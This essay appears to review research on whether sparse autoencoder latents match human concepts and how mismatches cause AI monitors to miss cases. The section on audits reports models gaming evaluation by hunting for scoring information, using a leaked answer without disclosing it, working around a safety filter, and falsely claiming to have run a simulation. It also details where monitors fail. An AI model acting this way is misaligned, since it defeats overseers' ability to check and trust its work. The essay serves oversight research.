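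In the comments, a defender of the hypothesis replies that such programs are too narrow to count. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they developed concepts for both as their abilities grew. In principle, a mind could do without the natural categories by simulating every particle, but this would take vastly more computation. The defender accepts that it would count against the hypothesis if highly capable, general-purpose systems with different goals formed different categories. At least until such systems exist, though, a defender can always blame a failure to converge on limited ability, which weakens the reply.

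The main evidence from today's models is about whether they resemble one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that large models can look alike by chance, because some similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions and deeper models offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled which caption went with which picture and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

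Across 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, the correlation between the language model's ability and a score that compares all items at once fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a score based only on whether the two models agree about each item's ten nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are close together, but find little evidence that they converge on an overall arrangement.

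That would fit with models grouping robins with sparrows but differing in their larger groups. Two later papers make this less certain. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the drop can come from how the correction treats the best-matching layers, which leaves overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares the links that join items into larger groups as the permitted distance grows, much as in simple clustering. Models converge on these links too, but much less on exact distances. So they may share something like a hierarchy of clusters, though it wouldn't necessarily match a human taxonomy.

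*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between models. The training data are one reason for caution. The language models learned from text that people wrote, and one of the five families of vision models trained on ImageNet labels, which come from WordNet. The models could therefore agree because they learned human ways of classifying things, whether or not those match real divisions in the world.

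AlphaZero avoids this problem because it learned from no human games. Earlier research found human chess concepts in its activations, which imitation can't explain. It also has unfamiliar concepts, which Schut and colleagues suggest come from differences in goals and capacity. AlphaZero plays as if its opponent will play perfectly, isn't rewarded for winning quickly and can calculate far more than a person. But chess is a small domain that people designed, so neither result is much evidence about categories such as "dog".

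The two sides could disagree about what the grandmasters' progress means. A defender of natural abstractions could say that capable minds picked up the same concepts once they had seen them used. *Abstractions are not Natural* takes the opposite view of a similar case, the dances honeybees use to tell each other where to find nectar. People understand these dances only because some researchers spent years working them out, and the essay doesn't count that as converging naturally on the bees' categories.

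## When would a mismatch hide what a model tracks from an overseer?

A mismatch between a model's categories and ours can mislead an overseer who relies on a latent's label to answer a question, such as whether the model is treating a conversation as medical. If the latent doesn't respond as its label suggests, the overseer may miss cases in which the model tracks the concept, or raise false alarms over cases in which it doesn't. Most mismatches are harmless, though. If a dictionary puts angels under birds, for example, anyone who looks at the pictures can see it.

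False alarms are easier to discover than missed cases, because the overseer can read the input that triggered each alarm, whereas a missed case triggers none. Even an overseer who investigates every alarm will therefore learn nothing about missed cases.

### Sorting mismatches by their effect

| Mismatch | Usual error | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A general latent is silent on some subtypes | Missed cases | Labelled examples of every subtype |
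| The label is wider than what the latent responds to | Missed cases | New examples written from the label |
| The label is narrower than what the latent responds to | False alarms | Reading many inputs that activate the latent, including weakly |
| One concept is scattered over many latents | Missed cases, if the overseer reads only a few of them | A classifier trained on labelled examples |
| The concept has no human name | Missed cases | No labelled test, because nobody can label examples of it |
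| The activations contain a hierarchy that the model doesn't use | False alarms about behaviour | Editing the activations |

A latent that fails to fire on some cases because of absorption looks the same to a reader as one whose label is too broad, but the two need different fixes. After absorption, the latent's direction still represents the general concept, and other latents respond to the cases it misses. If a latent labeled "animals" only ever responded to pets, the label is wrong, and a narrower one fixes the problem.

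Labels that are too narrow often come from looking only at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly. Cao and colleagues' "time" latent was weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", which nobody would have guessed from its strongest inputs.

Martin-Linares and Ling give punctuation as an example of a scattered concept. A large dictionary may have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the general category is what affects the model's behaviour. An overseer who searches for "punctuation" would find nothing and might conclude that the model doesn't track it.

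The last row covers cases like those in Sakata and colleagues' experiments, where a concept was easy to decode but editing it often didn't change the answer.

### A monitor that misses two subtypes in five

Suppose an overseer uses one latent, labelled "medical", to find medical conversations. These come in five equally common subtypes: injuries, medication, skin problems, pregnancy and mental health. The dictionary also has separate latents for pregnancy and mental health, which have absorbed those cases, so the "medical" latent doesn't fire on them. It therefore flags only 60 of every 100 medical conversations. Every conversation it flags is medical, so an overseer who reads only those will see nothing that contradicts the label.

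Whether a test exposes the gap depends on where the test cases come from:

| Test cases | Apparent catch rate |
|---|---|
| Conversations that activated the latent before | 100% |
| New conversations about injuries, medication and skin | 100% |
| Medical conversations picked at random | 60% |
| New conversations about pregnancy and mental health | 0% |

A random sample doesn't need to be large. The chance that ten random medical conversations all come from the three covered subtypes is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But drawing such a sample requires a way to recognise medical conversations without using the latent, which usually means paying people to label them.

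Rare subtypes are harder to find. If the absorbed cases made up only 2% of medical conversations, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them 36% of the time. The monitor would catch 98% of cases overall, but this would be inadequate if the missing 2% were the serious ones. The catch rate also depends on the mix of conversations. If pregnancy and mental health grew from 40% to 80% of medical conversations, the original monitor would catch only 20%, even though neither the model nor the dictionary had changed.

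Some real latents have good labels but fail to activate on some of the text those labels describe. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took passages that activate a latent, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. They used a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

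Bad imitations don't explain these failures. People who didn't know where the passages came from rated 79% of those that failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew wider.

The figure of 82 in 1,347, about 6%, is probably too low for the errors that matter here. The researchers tested only latents that were common enough and that still responded to shortened versions of their own examples, which excluded 79% of the latents in dictionaries of this size. Their test also starts from passages that activate the latent, so it finds latents that respond erratically but can easily overlook a subtype that is missing altogether. For the "medical" latent, the language model would write more passages about injuries, medication and skin, and the latent would pass the test.

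### Harmful intent: latents against a plain classifier

In the best-known practical test of SAEs for oversight, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried in 2025 to detect whether a user's request was harmful, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAE latents with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on the activations themselves.

The researchers expected the probe to do better on requests like those in its training data, since it was trained with labels and the SAE wasn't. But they thought SAE latents might do better on new kinds of requests, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including harmless requests that looked harmful.

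The score is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| What the classifier used | Requests like the training ones | New kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Activations rebuilt by the original SAE | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Activations rebuilt by an SAE further trained on chats | 0.002 lower | 0.039 lower |
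| About 20 latents | near perfect | clearly worse |
| The best single latent | clearly worse | worse, though close in some cases |

A drop of 0.048 means that about one pair in 20 comes out in the wrong order, compared with one in 1,000 for the plain probe. The loss is very small on familiar requests, so an overseer who tested only on those would have missed it. Smith and colleagues take the loss as a sign that the SAE discards information about harmful intent. Partly because of these results, their team gave SAE research a lower priority.

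SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless examples, they noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well without detecting harm. The researchers removed this and similar differences before training the probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's score of 0.999. But they think they could have found the problem without an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached similar conclusions with a wider range of datasets. Adding SAE classifiers to a set of simpler ones brought no consistent gain, and simple methods could also find accidental patterns.

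It is less clear why the latents did worse than the linear probe. The model may have no compact concept of harmful intent, so that the probe has to assemble one from many others, or it may have one that the SAE failed to find. Smith and colleagues don't choose between these explanations, but only the first would mean that the model's own concepts differ from ours.

The researcher Sam Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might do worse in this comparison. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one implies that the SAE failed to find the right concepts, whatever the reason.

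Another commenter in the same discussion raised the objection most relevant to oversight. Suppose the model tracks "schmarmful intent", which has a 0.98 correlation with harmful intent. If each applies to half of all requests, the two disagree on 1% of them. A latent that tracked the model's concept perfectly would then score worse than a probe trained on the human labels, even though the latent is the better guide to the model. The commenter compares this to a general commanding foreign troops with a slightly different idea of honour, who needs to understand that idea to predict what they will do.

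If an overseer wants to find harmful requests, the human labels are the right standard, and the linear probe is clearly better. But it would make more sense to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse, when the overseer wants to know what the model is tracking. The commenter suggests this test, but the DeepMind comparison didn't include it.

### The same model through different dictionaries

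A latent's label is less useful if the latent exists in only one sparse autoencoder (SAE). Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 latents each and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They report a consistency of about 0.80 for Top-K SAEs on language model activations, and argue that researchers should routinely measure it. To calculate consistency, they pair each latent in one dictionary with one in the other and average the cosines between their directions, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents match. If 60% of the pairs matched perfectly and the other 40% had a cosine of 0.5, the average would be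 0.80, even though 40% of the latents had no good counterpart.

The two papers also differ on which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found Top-K SAEs less consistent than those with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. In a synthetic test by Song and colleagues, Top-K SAEs recovered the true concepts with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for the L1 kind. A theorem explains their result. Two dictionaries that both reconstruct the data perfectly must be the same, apart from order and scale, if every activation combines a fixed small number of concepts, the data are varied enough and a further mathematical condition holds. The synthetic test came close to these conditions, with 16 concepts and exactly 16 latents, but nobody knows the right number of latents for a real model.

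Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-K SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 to see which latents reappeared across runs. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none.

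Removing some of the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents tended to respond to details of spelling. Substrings appeared in the automatic descriptions of 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones. The unstable latents' directions still lay in much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they weren't random noise, but each run divided that region up differently.

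This is fairly good news for an overseer, who can train several dictionaries and rely mainly on the latents that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from such latents, and after a little more training it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

But a stable latent can still have gaps. Absorption comes from the training objective, which is the same in every run, so a "medical" latent could reappear 96 times and fail to activate on pregnancy each time. If only some runs had the gap, their dictionaries could still match the others perfectly by direction, because absorption can leave a latent's direction unchanged, as in the elephant example.

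Dictionaries of different sizes can also differ because the smaller one misses information that the larger one captures. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some added information that improved the reconstruction, while others only duplicated what was already there.

Larger dictionaries also merged concepts. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. An overseer looking for "blue" would then have to check three latents. In a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues decomposed a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person",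 among others. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. An overseer would therefore need to decide which concept to look for before choosing a dictionary.

### What dictionaries have found in audits

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, its report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. It describes the company's first large-scale use of latents to monitor a model during training:

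1. The team listed concepts of concern, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested, and used contrasting pairs of texts to find latents for each. They added others that they had noticed in individual transcripts.
2. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a latent's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set.
3. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The team discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
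4. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

The third step is necessary because a label such as "deception" doesn't distinguish deceiving someone from reading a story about it. The threshold also guarantees false alarms. If the team had used 20 unrelated latents, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would have exceeded at least one threshold.

The monitor did find real problems. In one case, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched its files for information about how its task would be scored, and the model eventually found it. In another, the model was told not to read certain records containing the answer to its task, but an overly broad search returned the answer anyway. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. After the answer appeared, latents for cheating and privileged information became strongly active, and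 the model used the answer without saying where it came from. The latents helped separate the accident from what followed, which is difficult to do from the model's actions alone.

However, the labels could suggest more than the latents showed. When a safety filter blocked one of the model's actions and the model looked for a workaround, latents labeled as policy violation and secrecy were active, although its text mentioned neither. A second tool, which describes activations in words, indicated that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the model getting around a check, not a belief that this was wrong.

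A label also didn't reliably predict what a latent would make the model do. The team took a transcript in which the model searched for login credentials and strengthened a latent for "unsafe and risky code". The model then searched less and often refused to continue. Weakening the latent also reduced the searching, because the model then approached the task in ordinary ways. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky act and its badness, so that strengthening it slightly makes the model more likely to consider the act, while strengthening it a lot triggers refusal. The effects of individual latents also often changed during training, so an overseer can't assume that an earlier test still holds.

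These are the clearest published cases of latents revealing what a model tracked during an unwanted action. But they are all successes, and the card doesn't estimate how many similar episodes the latents missed, so the monitor could have a gap like the "medical" one. Some of the analyses used early versions of the model.

Simpler methods may sometimes work as well as SAEs. In an auditing game, where teams try to discover a model's hidden aim, SAEs at first looked like one of the best tools. Marks, who helped run the game, says that searching the training data by meaning later turned out to be a good alternative.

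Anthropic's methods for studying model internals have changed quickly. In February 2026, its card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed SAE latents among the methods the company had experimented with. By September, the section on model internals in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relied on *natural language autoencoders*, which turn an activation into a written description. In one test, the model wrote that it had run a simulation, but the descriptions of its activations indicated that it was making this up. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), part of the motive was that the outputs of SAEs "don't speak for themselves".

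An overseer who reads written descriptions doesn't depend on a fixed list of labelled latents, but the mismatch remains because the descriptions must still use human words for concepts that have no human name. In the April card, Anthropic also warned that a tool of this kind may invent details, and it trusted a description mainly when the same concept appeared at several places in the text.

### Weighing the remedies

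An overseer can counter absorption by monitoring a whole family of latents. Adding the pregnancy and mental health latents to the monitor catches all 100 medical conversations, but it may also cause false alarms. In Zhang and colleagues' study of first letters, about half the tokens that activated absorbing latents didn't begin with the letter. At that rate, the two added latents would catch the 40 missed conversations and flag 40 irrelevant ones, so 100 of the 140 alarms, or about 71%, would be correct.

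Finding the family is the harder part, since a typical letter in one dictionary had about 79 absorbing latents. A good learned hierarchy would help an overseer most with this step. Grandien and colleagues point out that with a reliable graph of parents and children, someone could select or adjust a whole branch at once instead of finding its members one by one. The graphs they tested weren't reliable enough for that.

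A supervised probe doesn't need the family, because absorption leaves the "medical" direction in the activations. A probe that learns this direction from examples about injuries and skin should also detect pregnancy. Probes can also detect concepts that no latent represents. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the researchers' tests for that property.

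But a probe is trained only to predict its labels, and it may do so by detecting question marks instead of harm. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a comparison on a grammatical task in GPT-2 small, where SAEs trained on text for that task performed almost as well as a dictionary built from the task's known attributes. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, though they had also received less tuning. An overseer interested in a particular subject may therefore do better with a dictionary trained on that subject.

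Using several dictionaries helps only to the extent that they miss different subtypes. If each of three dictionaries independently had a 40% chance of missing a subtype, all three would miss it about 6% of the time. If they share the same cause of absorption, all three could miss it close to 40% of the time. Mixing sizes and designs should therefore work better than repeating one design with new starting weights.

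Causal tests are the only remedy here that addresses concepts the model represents but doesn't use. They also show how a latent affects behaviour, which can't be learned from its label. The tests take more work than reading activations, and a failed edit is ambiguous. The choice of latent also matters. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, contrary to some earlier results, so it would be premature to rule out SAEs for this purpose.

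### Would a few reliable concepts be enough?

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually list everything a model represents, so that an overseer could check the list for anything dangerous. For that to work, the list would have to be complete, accurate and organised by something close to a readable taxonomy. The evidence on gaps, merging and instability counts heavily against this plan.

On a more modest view, an overseer needs only a few concepts and can ignore the rest of the tree. The harmful intent result supports this, since a probe detected that concept almost perfectly in a model whose dictionary represented it poorly. Marks also doubts that exhaustive, precise interpretation is worth much more than a rough version. He argues that if reading a model's internals is ever going to be useful, a vague reading should be useful already. Anthropic's monitor is an example of a rough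 reading, since it started from a short list of concepts and relied on people to sort out the errors.

The main objection to probes is that the overseer has to choose the concepts. A monitor for deception won't notice a strategy like those found in AlphaZero's activations, which even grandmasters had no name for. How much this matters depends on how much of the value of interpretation comes from finding problems nobody expected. Marks estimates only about 35%. He expects more value from known problems for which nobody can collect clean labels. For example, a model may tell people either what it believes or what it thinks they believe, and the two may produce the same answer on every question people can check. A probe can't learn the difference from such data, but someone who understood the latents might be able to tell which the model was doing. Another participant doubted that this problem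 would often arise if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretation.

Even a short list of concepts requires some taxonomy, because the overseer needs a good account of each concept's subtypes. Testing the "medical" monitor properly, for example, required knowing that pregnancy and mental health belong under "medical" and finding examples of each. The model's tree doesn't have to match ours for this. Medical subtypes are fairly easy to list because textbooks and hospital departments already supply them, but it is much harder to know when a list of the kinds of deception is complete.
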